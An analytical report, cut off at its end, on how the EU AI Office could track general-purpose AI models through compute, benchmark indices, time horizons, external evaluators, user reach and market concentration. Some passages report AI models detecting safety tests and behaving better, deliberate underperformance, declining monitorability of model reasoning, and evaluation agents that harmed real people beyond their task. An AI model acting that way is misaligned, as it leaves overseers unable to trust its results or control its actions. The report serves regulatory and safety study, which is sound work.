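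Besides the efficiency gains and reinforcement learning that Hacker and colleagues mention, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation as a reason why compute is becoming a poorer guide to capability. Epoch AI's tests include a good example of efficiency. The Chinese model DeepSeek-v2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimated 4.6 × 10^24 from its benchmark scores, more than four times as much. This isn't conclusive, because a model can also do well on a benchmark if it has seen similar questions in training.

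Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The guidelines leave a fairly large gap here, because they let a provider exclude the compute used to train the larger model. A company could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model it never sells, then use that model's outputs to train a smaller one with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model would stay below the threshold even if it had most of the larger one's capabilities. The company would have to count the compute it used to generate private training data, but that might not be enough to bring the total up to the threshold.

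Companies can also get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer each time someone uses it. This doesn't change the training compute, so the same notification could describe a mediocre assistant or, with a hundred times more computation per question, a very good one. To tell which, the Office has to rely on testing the model at the settings customers can buy.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, companies can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. (Heim also worked on the Joint Research Centre's compute study, so the two publications are not independent endorsements.) Their point about timing is hard to rebut, since a planned training run has a compute budget months before anyone can test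 the model. Their point about verification is weaker, judging by how few of Epoch AI's estimates are precise. A figure in FLOP leaves less room for argument than a judgement about how dangerous a model is, but the Office can only check it if it gets chip logs or cloud bills.

Compute is still a reasonably good basis for asking a company to notify the Office, but a rather poor measure of danger. A provider whose harmless model exceeds the threshold can object, with some legal fees and delay, but nobody has to notify the Office about a dangerous model that falls below it. This is a reason to keep the notification threshold low, even if the Commission reserves the full duties for fewer models. The Commission has mentioned additional thresholds as an option, but the Act currently ties notification and the stricter duties to the same condition, so separating them might need new legislation. For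 models below the threshold, the Office will need capability tests, and a Joint Research Centre study proposes a way to identify the most advanced models from benchmark scores.

### Models the list can miss

**Modified open-weight models.** Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. Under the guidelines, whoever alters it normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the alteration uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1-405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP for a new model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute of a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of that threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Modifiers who know less about the original model may therefore face a stricter limit.

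The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the limit. But it notes that safeguards are easier to remove from an open model, and that removing them may take only a tiny amount of training. A version that lost its safeguards this way would have no new provider, so nobody would have to notify the Office about it.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) discusses directly measuring how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. An evaluator would compare the two versions' capability profiles, or their answers question by question. The paper also describes proxies such as the compute and data used in the modification, which are closer to what the Commission chose. Comparing answers should reveal a version that has stopped refusing dangerous requests, if the evaluator includes such requests.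 The Office couldn't do this for every variant, but it could regularly check the most popular ones. Epoch AI already searches the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models.

**Providers outside the EU.** A provider from a third country must appoint a representative in the Union before it places a model on the market, so the Office has at least a contact there. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. A small open model from abroad can therefore spread through Europe even though its provider has no representative in the Union.

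A foreign developer can also clearly bar customers from using its model in the Union. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider, even though the company may not know how much compute the developer used. The Office should therefore look for foreign models inside European products as well as reading developers' announcements. A developer that has not excluded the Union remains the provider, even if it supplied the model to a customer elsewhere who then brought the model into Europe.

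A list limited to models on sale would leave out models that companies use only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its incident report, OpenAI attributed the broadest confirmed role to an internal-only research model, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

Whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally is still open to argument. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four ways to read Article 2(1) as including them. But a company could try to rely on Article 2's exceptions for scientific research and for development work before a model reaches the market. The Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union.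 A model that runs a company's customer service would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether one that helps researchers build the next model would.

A company that believes its model is exempt won't notify the Office, and outsiders have no product to test. An employee might still report the model through the whistleblower tool that Mätzler says the Office has launched.

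## Tracking what the models can do

Training compute gives the AI Office a rough measure of how much work went into a model, but not of what the model can do. Article 51 of the AI Act, in the version on ai-act-law.eu, directly bases the assessment of capability on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a standard way of marking the answers.

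The Office can learn little about a trend from one benchmark result. It needs a measure that stays comparable over several years and dozens of models. Few benchmarks last that long, because the best models come to solve nearly every problem in them.

### One score from many benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a Joint Research Centre study, tries to get around this by combining benchmarks. It starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The benchmarks should be widely accepted, diverse and public. As a rough guide, each should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. The worked example, from early 2025, has 33 models and four benchmarks.

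The calculation has three steps:

1. For each benchmark, subtract the average score of all the models and divide by the spread of the scores. This puts every benchmark on the same scale.
2. Run a principal components analysis. Each model is a point in a space with four dimensions, one per benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The analysis finds the line through the cloud along which the models differ most.
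3. Read off each model's position on that line, which is its capability score.

With the averages and spreads held fixed, the regulator only has to multiply each of the four benchmark results by a fixed weight, add the products and subtract 5.25.

For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the sum looks like this:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o's result | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge, ten options per question | 0.735 | 2.60 | 1.91 |
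| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that are hard for experts | 0.439 | 3.27 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest level of a mathematics test | 0.476 | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 0.902 | 1.98 | 1.79 |

The products add up to 6.23, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.98. (Hobbhahn and colleagues get 0.99 because they don't round the weights.)

The regulator sets the cut-off by choosing a model it considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o for illustration, so a model needed a score of 0.99 to count as having high-impact capabilities. Nine of the 33 models reached it, including GPT-4o. Llama 3.1-405B scored only 0.52, although Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is almost four times the legal threshold. Its provider could cite that result in an objection.

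The single score accounts for 69% of the variation between the models. A model that was excellent at biology and mediocre at everything else would get a mediocre score, even though a regulator worried about biological weapons would want to know about it. The score is a fair way to identify the most advanced models under the Act, but it can't replace tests for particular dangers.

The elaborate mathematics also adds less than one might expect. The four benchmarks contribute almost equally, and a plain average of their results would put the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar simplified version, which a regulator that may have to defend its method in court should probably prefer.

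### Errors near the cut-off

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable the ranking is. When they removed MMLU-Pro, the Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.91, where 1 means the rankings are identical. Of the 528 possible pairs among the 33 models, 23 switched order. The ranking was also stable when they removed models from the table or added random noise to the results.

The paper concludes that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. That is true of the ranking as a whole, but a company with a model near the cut-off cares about that model's position. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would have passed the cut-off with 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond. That gap is smaller than the smallest noise in the stability test, which had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A regulator should therefore treat the cut-off as a band and run more tests on any model inside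 it.

The example table also has some obvious faults. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it repeatedly hit its output limit before answering. Llama-2-7B, a small, old model, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above OpenAI's far stronger o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled a few gaps in the table with statistical estimates, and the Llama score is probably one of them. They call the table a proof of concept and want a much more rigorous version for real use.

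Such faults matter more if the regulator tests in stages, as they suggest. To save money, it would first give each model only MMLU-Pro, and stop there if the model scored below 65%. Models that passed would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with pass marks of 40% and 45%, before the expensive agent tests. DeepSeek-R1 got 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so one of the best open models of its time would have failed the first stage. The Office should have someone read a sample of the answers before it accepts a low score.

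A provider might also want a low score, because a high one brings extra duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage this, since customers see the same benchmarks. They would also forbid training on the test questions, and if the regulator got a much better result with the same method, that result would override the provider's. They admit that a provider could more easily get a low score on purpose in tests of agents, where the set-up involves more choices.

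### When the frontier moves

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that every six months the regulator drop benchmarks that the best models have solved, add new ones and move the cut-off so that it still separates the most advanced models from the others. They count a benchmark as solved once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

A higher cut-off can shorten the list a lot. According to the paper, OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference model than GPT-4o by July 2025. If the regulator used o1-preview, which scored 2.79, as the reference, only two of the nine models would stay above the cut-off.

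The formula also has a ceiling. A model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score 4.90, and o3-mini already scored 3.11 in early 2025. Near the ceiling, two models can get almost the same score when one is far more capable, and the trend will seem to flatten even if progress hasn't slowed.

New benchmarks solve that problem, but a 2.0 on the new set doesn't mean the same thing as a 2.0 on the old one, so scores can't be compared directly over time. Statistical offices have the same trouble when they change the basket of goods in a price index. The usual remedy is to use both sets for a while. The Office would run a dozen models on both and use the results to convert old scores into new ones. It should also keep the old averages fixed in the meantime, because if it recalculated them each time a strong model was added, every older model's score would fall.

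### A second trigger for dangerous behaviour

Capability alone doesn't determine whether a model is dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a double trigger that combines the capability score with safety benchmarks. These benchmarks measure harmful behaviour, for example how often a model helps with a dangerous request.

Vanschoren also proposes testing in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would undergo the cheap capability tests and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded the capability threshold, showed warning signs or were meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis would then undergo thorough tests for specific risks.

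The tiers partly defeat the purpose of the second trigger. A mediocre model could be unusually helpful to someone who wants to make a nerve agent, yet never be given the chemical weapons test because it falls below the capability threshold, shows no sign of manipulation and isn't meant for a hospital. Giving every model a short set of questions on each of the four risks in the Code of Practice would catch most of these cases at modest cost.

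Under the rules for listing and designating models, a regulator can't remove a highly capable model from the list for good safety results, and can't easily add a weak model for bad ones. For now, safety benchmarks are more useful for deciding which models to examine first.

Safety evaluations are much less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity tests fairly well developed, but thinks those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One survey he cites lists 144 safety evaluations, many very narrow. AI Luminate, a broader set from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, and many models fail more than 10% of its tests.

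### Time horizons

Vanschoren lists the time horizon among the tests for loss of control, although it measures a model's ability, not whether the model would resist control. The measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model has a given chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs.

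METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records their times. Then it runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and p is one half. If H is 12 hours and b is 0.7 (an illustrative figure), the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human about three hours.

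The unit is easy to understand and, unlike a percentage, has no built-in maximum. But a 50% success rate suits few purposes. A hospital needs far more reliability, while an attacker who can keep retrying may need much less.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours late that year. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

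The range is so wide because too few tasks were hard enough to test the models' limits. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The choice of statistical method also matters more when there are few hard tasks. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

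On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress is clearer on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

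#### What the trend is good for

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing seems more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

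The period also matters. Vanschoren cites a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and Newsroom America gives four months. The first rate implies roughly threefold growth in a year and the second eightfold. The error range for Opus 4.6 covers more than three and a half doublings, which exceeds a year of progress even at the faster rate. An action threshold such as "40 hours" would be almost meaningless with errors of this size. The Office would do better to act on a sustained change in the doubling time, measured over several models.

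Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So the pace of progress can change even while the line on METR's chart stays straight.

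The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. METR's human testers resemble new employees who don't know the project, and most tasks come from software, machine learning or cybersecurity. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark figures are conversions from another index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, a 12-hour horizon doesn't prove that a model can do a day and a half of an employee's job.

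### Capability indices and government trend reports

The index that Naam converted is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI. Like the Joint Research Centre method, it combines many benchmark results into one number. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models don't all need to have taken the same tests. This makes it better suited to a long series, because old and new benchmarks can overlap without anyone filling in missing scores.

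Unlike hours, index points have no natural meaning, so the rate of change is again the useful information. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on METR's review of Anthropic, that an internal version of the index rose about twice as fast at the company between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. A regulator that watched only public models would learn of such a change later.

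The Office learns little from either series about chemical or biological risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, covers these along with cyber capabilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. According to techUK's summary, the models' knowledge of chemistry and biology is now well beyond PhD level. AISI also tests models before release, which outside groups often can't do.

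A summary by subject is closer to what the AI Office needs than one general score. But a model that knows more than a PhD graduate might still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work, so the Office would want a separate measure of that ability.

### How far a capability has spread

A dangerous capability is easier to contain while only one company's closed model has it. The Office can better estimate how long that will last by tracking how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones and how much it costs to reach a given benchmark score.

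To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, an official picks a score, finds the first closed model to reach it and counts the months until an open-weight model does too. In the Joint Research Centre table, for example, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a score of 0.99. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model released four months later, in September, has a score of 1.11. The table has no open-weight match for o1-preview, also released that September. DeepSeek-R1 might have been one in January 2025, but its run failed, so a single faulty test could hide the end of the lag.

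In late 2026, the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. This lag limits how long the Office has to respond to a dangerous new capability. If a test shows that a new closed model can break into a certain kind of industrial control system, operators have about that long to fix the weakness before anyone can download a model with the same ability and remove its safeguards. The actual lag may be longer than benchmark scores indicate if developers of open models train them to do well on well-known tests.

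The cost indicator tracks how much a user must pay to reach a fixed score. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs €10,000 in computing today would cost about €770 in a year and €59 in two. Small criminal groups would soon be able to afford a capability that only governments and large companies can afford now.

That calculation assumes that dangerous tasks get cheaper as fast as benchmark questions, which may not be true. Companies also sell access at a discount to win customers, so a price can fall without any technical progress. The Office should record the number of words or tokens a model uses per task along with the price.

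### Results that depend on how someone tests

Even a good series can mislead if the individual results are wrong. Models train on huge amounts of internet text, where many benchmark questions and answers are freely available, so a model may reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest hidden test questions, and AI Luminate already mixes public and private ones. The Office could give each model both kinds at the same level of difficulty and treat a large gap between the results as a sign of memorisation.

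Keeping test questions secret doesn't help much if the company knows what kind of task to expect. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's collection had very few tasks in some length ranges, that many of those were cybersecurity contests, and that a published paper describes them. A company could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar contests without seeing the actual tasks.

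A model's performance also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it run code, search the web or edit files and feeds the results back. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before picking one for the main test, so part of any improvement may come from a better scaffold. The Office should report two results for each model, one using the same simple tools every year to keep the trend comparable, and one using the best tools available, because an attacker would use those.

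A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would with real users, which would make its safety score too favourable. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). More realistic test environments help, since inconsistent data or odd replies from a tool can reveal the test.

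Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, or have another AI system do so, but this safeguard is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make misbehaviour possible to catch are declining. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are declining faster than AISI's researchers expected. A clean result in a safety test is therefore weaker evidence than it was a few years ago, and the Office needs to compare it with what happens after release.

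Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, while poor tools or deliberate underperformance make it look less capable. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a high score on questions the model hasn't seen is strong evidence that it has the capability, but a low score may only mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough.

### The regulator's own tests and outside evaluators

The AI Office can't rely only on other people's results, because a regulator needs results for every model on its list, on a schedule it controls. METR takes at least one to two weeks to test a model, has limited capacity and skips some releases. Its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

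Running tests in-house gives the Office that control and lets it keep questions secret, but it also brings risks. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed the design of the tests. By 1 October, it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI has specialist teams and had help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whereas the AI Office has a single safety unit, which would find such work harder to do securely.

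Outside evaluators can supply the missing expertise, and providers of models with systemic risk are already expected to involve them under the Code of Practice. But a provider that picks and pays an evaluator has some influence over the result, so the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report in October.

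The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* sets out a proposal that evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to test for systemic risks and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants were generally positive but raised concerns and suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and managerial independence. The Office says its views may still change.

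Financial independence will be hard to achieve in a field this small. If the Office excluded everyone who had ever worked for a large AI company or taken its money, it might have few qualified evaluators left. It could instead require evaluators to disclose such ties and limit the share of their income that comes from one provider. Evaluators would be more independent still if all providers paid into a shared fund and the Office assigned the evaluators.

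An independent evaluator also needs access and the freedom to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that when METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Scoring only the evaluator would miss such restrictions, so the Office should also ask what the provider let the evaluator see and whether the Office can read the full results.

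For routine tracking, the Office should probably run a small set of cheap tests on every listed model, using hidden questions and a fixed set of tools. Specialists would do the expensive and dangerous work, such as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. The Office should repeat a sample of the specialists' tests, choosing models whose results are close to a threshold or surprisingly low.

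## Measuring use, concentration and dependence in the market

A model gets the same score on a capability test whether it has ten users or a hundred million. To judge how much damage a fault could do, the AI Office also needs to know how many people use the model, which businesses couldn't work without it and whether the company behind it can pay its debts. The Office has much poorer data on these questions than on capabilities.

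### Counting a model's users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's outside studies, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose programs send requests to the model, but not people who read an AI-written article. If such indirect exposure were included, every internet user would count toward the reach of every major model.

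The definition also does not account for where people use the model. A model with 3,000 users has a tiny reach even if all of them work in emergency departments. Röttger and colleagues accept that use in critical settings may create systemic risk but leave it outside their study, so the Office would have to measure this dependence separately.

They want the figures to come from whichever company makes the model available to users. They call these companies "model providers", but many of them would not be providers under the AI Act, so "hosts" is a clearer name. A host would count differently depending on how people get access:

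| Access | What the host counts each month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| App or website with accounts | Accounts that send the model more than N requests | Someone has to choose N |
| App or website without accounts | Internet addresses that send more than N requests | One person may use several addresses |
| Programming interface (API) | Customers that send more than N requests | One customer may run an app with thousands of users |

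N should be more than one, to exclude people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users. Röttger and colleagues reject two simpler measures for APIs. Counting access keys doesn't work because one customer can create many keys and use them for different models, and counting requests doesn't work because one program can send millions.

Counting API customers can seriously understate use, because a single customer might be a bank with a chatbot for all its clients. The proposed solution is to make the bank report too, because it hosts the chatbot.

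#### Double counting

When several hosts report users of the same model, some people are counted more than once. Suppose a developer reports 5 million monthly users of its own app, a search company whose assistant runs on the same model reports 3 million, and an office software company whose product also uses it reports 2 million. The reports add up to 10 million, but if a million people use all three products and another million use exactly two, only 7 million people use the model. If the threshold were 8 million, the combined reports would put the model above it even though its actual number of users is below it.

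The search company and the software company would also appear in the developer's report as two API customers, which hardly matters in a total of 10 million. Röttger and colleagues expect the overall effect of double counting to be negligible. But they give no data on how many people use one model through several products, and the overlap could be large for a model inside popular office software. The hosts can't easily measure this overlap because none of them knows who the others' customers are.

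#### Two thresholds for reporting

Under the proposal, only hosts above a certain size would send the regulator a standard spreadsheet every month. Röttger and colleagues expect this threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. The regulator would then add up the figures for each model. If the total exceeded a second, much higher threshold, perhaps in the millions, the model's reach would count as a factor in systemic risk.

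Nobody can set either number well yet, because very little information on use in the EU is public. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose starting the reporting several months before any duties depend on it. They expect a few hosts to serve most users, so the regulator could then choose a reporting threshold that covers, say, 90% of users.

They leave open whether the AI Act allows any of this. Many hosts only build products on someone else's model, so the Office would probably have to ask them to report voluntarily, at least at first.

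### The presumption at 10,000 business users

The AI Act contains a much lower number. Annex XIII presumes wide reach at 10,000 registered business users in the Union, or roughly one in 3,000 of the EU's more than 30 million businesses. The Digital Services Act reserves its systemic-risk duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, as Hacker and colleagues point out. Although one threshold counts businesses and the other counts people, a popular model would still reach the AI Act's threshold long before a platform reached that of the Digital Services Act.

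The annex requires only that the model has been "made available to" these businesses, which may make the threshold even easier to meet. If a cloud company with 10,000 European business customers adds a model to its catalogue, the model is arguably available to all of them on the first day, even if nobody ever uses it. The annex also lists the number of registered end users as a criterion but gives no figure.

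The presumption puts a model under the stricter duties only if the Commission then designates it. It works reasonably well as a reason to look more closely at a model, but it can't help the Office tell a widely used model from a very widely used one. The monthly reports would serve that purpose.

### Weekly users and monthly users

For now, the Office mostly has the figures that companies choose to announce. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in total. A month later, Alphabet, Google's parent company, said its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. These figures don't show that OpenAI has about 20% more users, because one counts weekly users and the other counts monthly users.

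If 100 people open an app every day and another 300 open it once in a four-week month, the app has 400 monthly users but only about 175 in a typical week. A company with many occasional users therefore looks much bigger when users are counted monthly rather than weekly. OpenAI's monthly figure must be at least 1.2 billion, and Gemini's weekly figure is probably well below 1 billion. OpenAI is very likely ahead on either measure, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

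The two figures also differ in scope, because OpenAI gave a total for the company and Alphabet a total for one app. Both are worldwide and count the users of products, which may switch between several models without notice. To compare the companies, the Office would need figures from each that cover the same period and territory and use the same definition of a user.

### Surveys and official statistics

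Röttger and colleagues consider surveys inadequate for measuring reach. People often know that they use ChatGPT but not which model answers them, and a large monthly survey in every member state would be expensive. They also reject public data such as downloads, search volume and news coverage, which measure popularity rather than use. Closed models have no downloads to count, and a company can inflate online mentions of its model.

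These are good reasons not to designate a model based on a survey, but surveys still seem well worth having as a rough check on what hosts report. They can estimate how many people use several products built on the same model, which the hosts can't. They can also reveal implausible reports. If one in ten European adults said they used a chatbot every week and its host had reported 2 million users, the Office would have good reason to question the host's figure.

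Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, already runs a yearly survey of AI use among businesses with at least ten employees. The share using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Among large businesses it was 55% in 2025, and among small ones 17%. In a separate Eurostat survey, about a third of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI tools in 2025.

Official statistics like these are good for comparing countries and years, but they are a poor measure of dependence. A firm that uses image recognition to sort parcels counts the same as one that has handed its whole customer service to a chatbot. Eurostat could improve the statistics quite cheaply by asking businesses which company's model they mainly use and what would happen if that model stopped working for a week.

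### Do small influences add up?

Röttger and colleagues worry about reach mainly because of bias. A chatbot might, for example, tend to argue against AI regulation or put gender stereotypes into the stories it writes. Each conversation has a slight effect at most, but they argue that across millions of users the effects add up and change what a society believes. They think this harm is less severe than the dangers from frontier capabilities, but almost certainly happening already.

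Chatbots can persuade people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, which found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But survey experiments typically guarantee that the persuasive conversation takes place, so they don't measure how often one happens in ordinary life, where people ask chatbots about things like recipes and spreadsheets.

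Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore tested persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot service, recruited registered voters in three US states, and paid them to spend four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups for another eight weeks.

In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue, whenever there was a natural opening, against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

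| Result | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% range for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

(A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes differ from one another.)

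The hidden persuasion mostly failed because basic income so rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after Velez and colleagues, worried by the low numbers, had added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app. The brief mentions were also weak. Participants in the top third for openings in earlier conversations received 2.4 times as many arguments as those in the bottom third, but their attitudes moved no further.

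This doesn't refute the claim that small influences add up. If a chatbot shifted 20 million voters by one point, that would be 200,000 votes, and Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. But the range in the table includes both no effect and a shift of 740,000 votes. They would expect a smaller effect on a more polarised issue than basic income, on which few Americans have firm views. On the other hand, they kept the chatbot's instructions restrained and did not train the model to persuade.

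The experiment is also a fairly narrow test of what Röttger and colleagues fear, a slant across many subjects over years. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, but eight weeks is a short time for a prejudice to form.

A regulator can estimate a chatbot's overall influence by multiplying its reach, the share of users who get slanted answers, and the effect on each of those users. In the experiment, the hidden instructions raised the share of people who received an argument by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on them was 0.068 standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives about 0.035, which matches the overall result apart from rounding. An official who knew only that 20 million people used the chatbot could not have estimated its influence.

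The Office could look for slanted answers without any user data by asking the most popular chatbots the same few hundred political questions every month and checking whether the answers change. Velez and colleagues recommend such independent audits because covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Users may notice some of it. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Even the restrained version in the experiment made participants slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Regular audits would be most useful for detecting slants that users miss.

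### Measuring concentration

Bias in one chatbot matters more if everyone uses that chatbot. Economists commonly measure how far a few companies dominate a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). They square each company's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With four companies that have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the sum is:

1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

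The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred companies of equal size score 100. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for a market scoring 3,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so if a company with 40% of that market bought one with 10%, the index would rise to 3,800.

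Anyone can do this arithmetic. It is much harder to decide what the shares are shares of. Here are the same four imaginary companies by three measures:

| Company | Share of users | Share of revenue | Share of text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a free chatbot | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| B, which sells to large businesses | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| **HHI** | **3,000** | **4,250** | **2,500** |

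The best measure of market share depends on the risk. Share of users suits political bias, revenue is a better indicator of a company's power to raise prices, and the amount of text processed is a rough guide to how much work businesses have handed over to AI. An official who wanted to raise the alarm could pick revenue, and a lobbyist who wanted to play down the risk could pick text processed.

The mismatch between weekly and monthly figures also affects the index. If OpenAI and Gemini were the whole market, the index would be 5,041 using their announced figures, but 5,848 if only half of Gemini's monthly users opened the app in a given week.

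A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers pays the developer nothing, so this use doesn't appear in sales figures, and the company may not report it to anyone. Where such models are popular, an index built from sales will make the market look more concentrated than it is.

### Dependence that market shares hide

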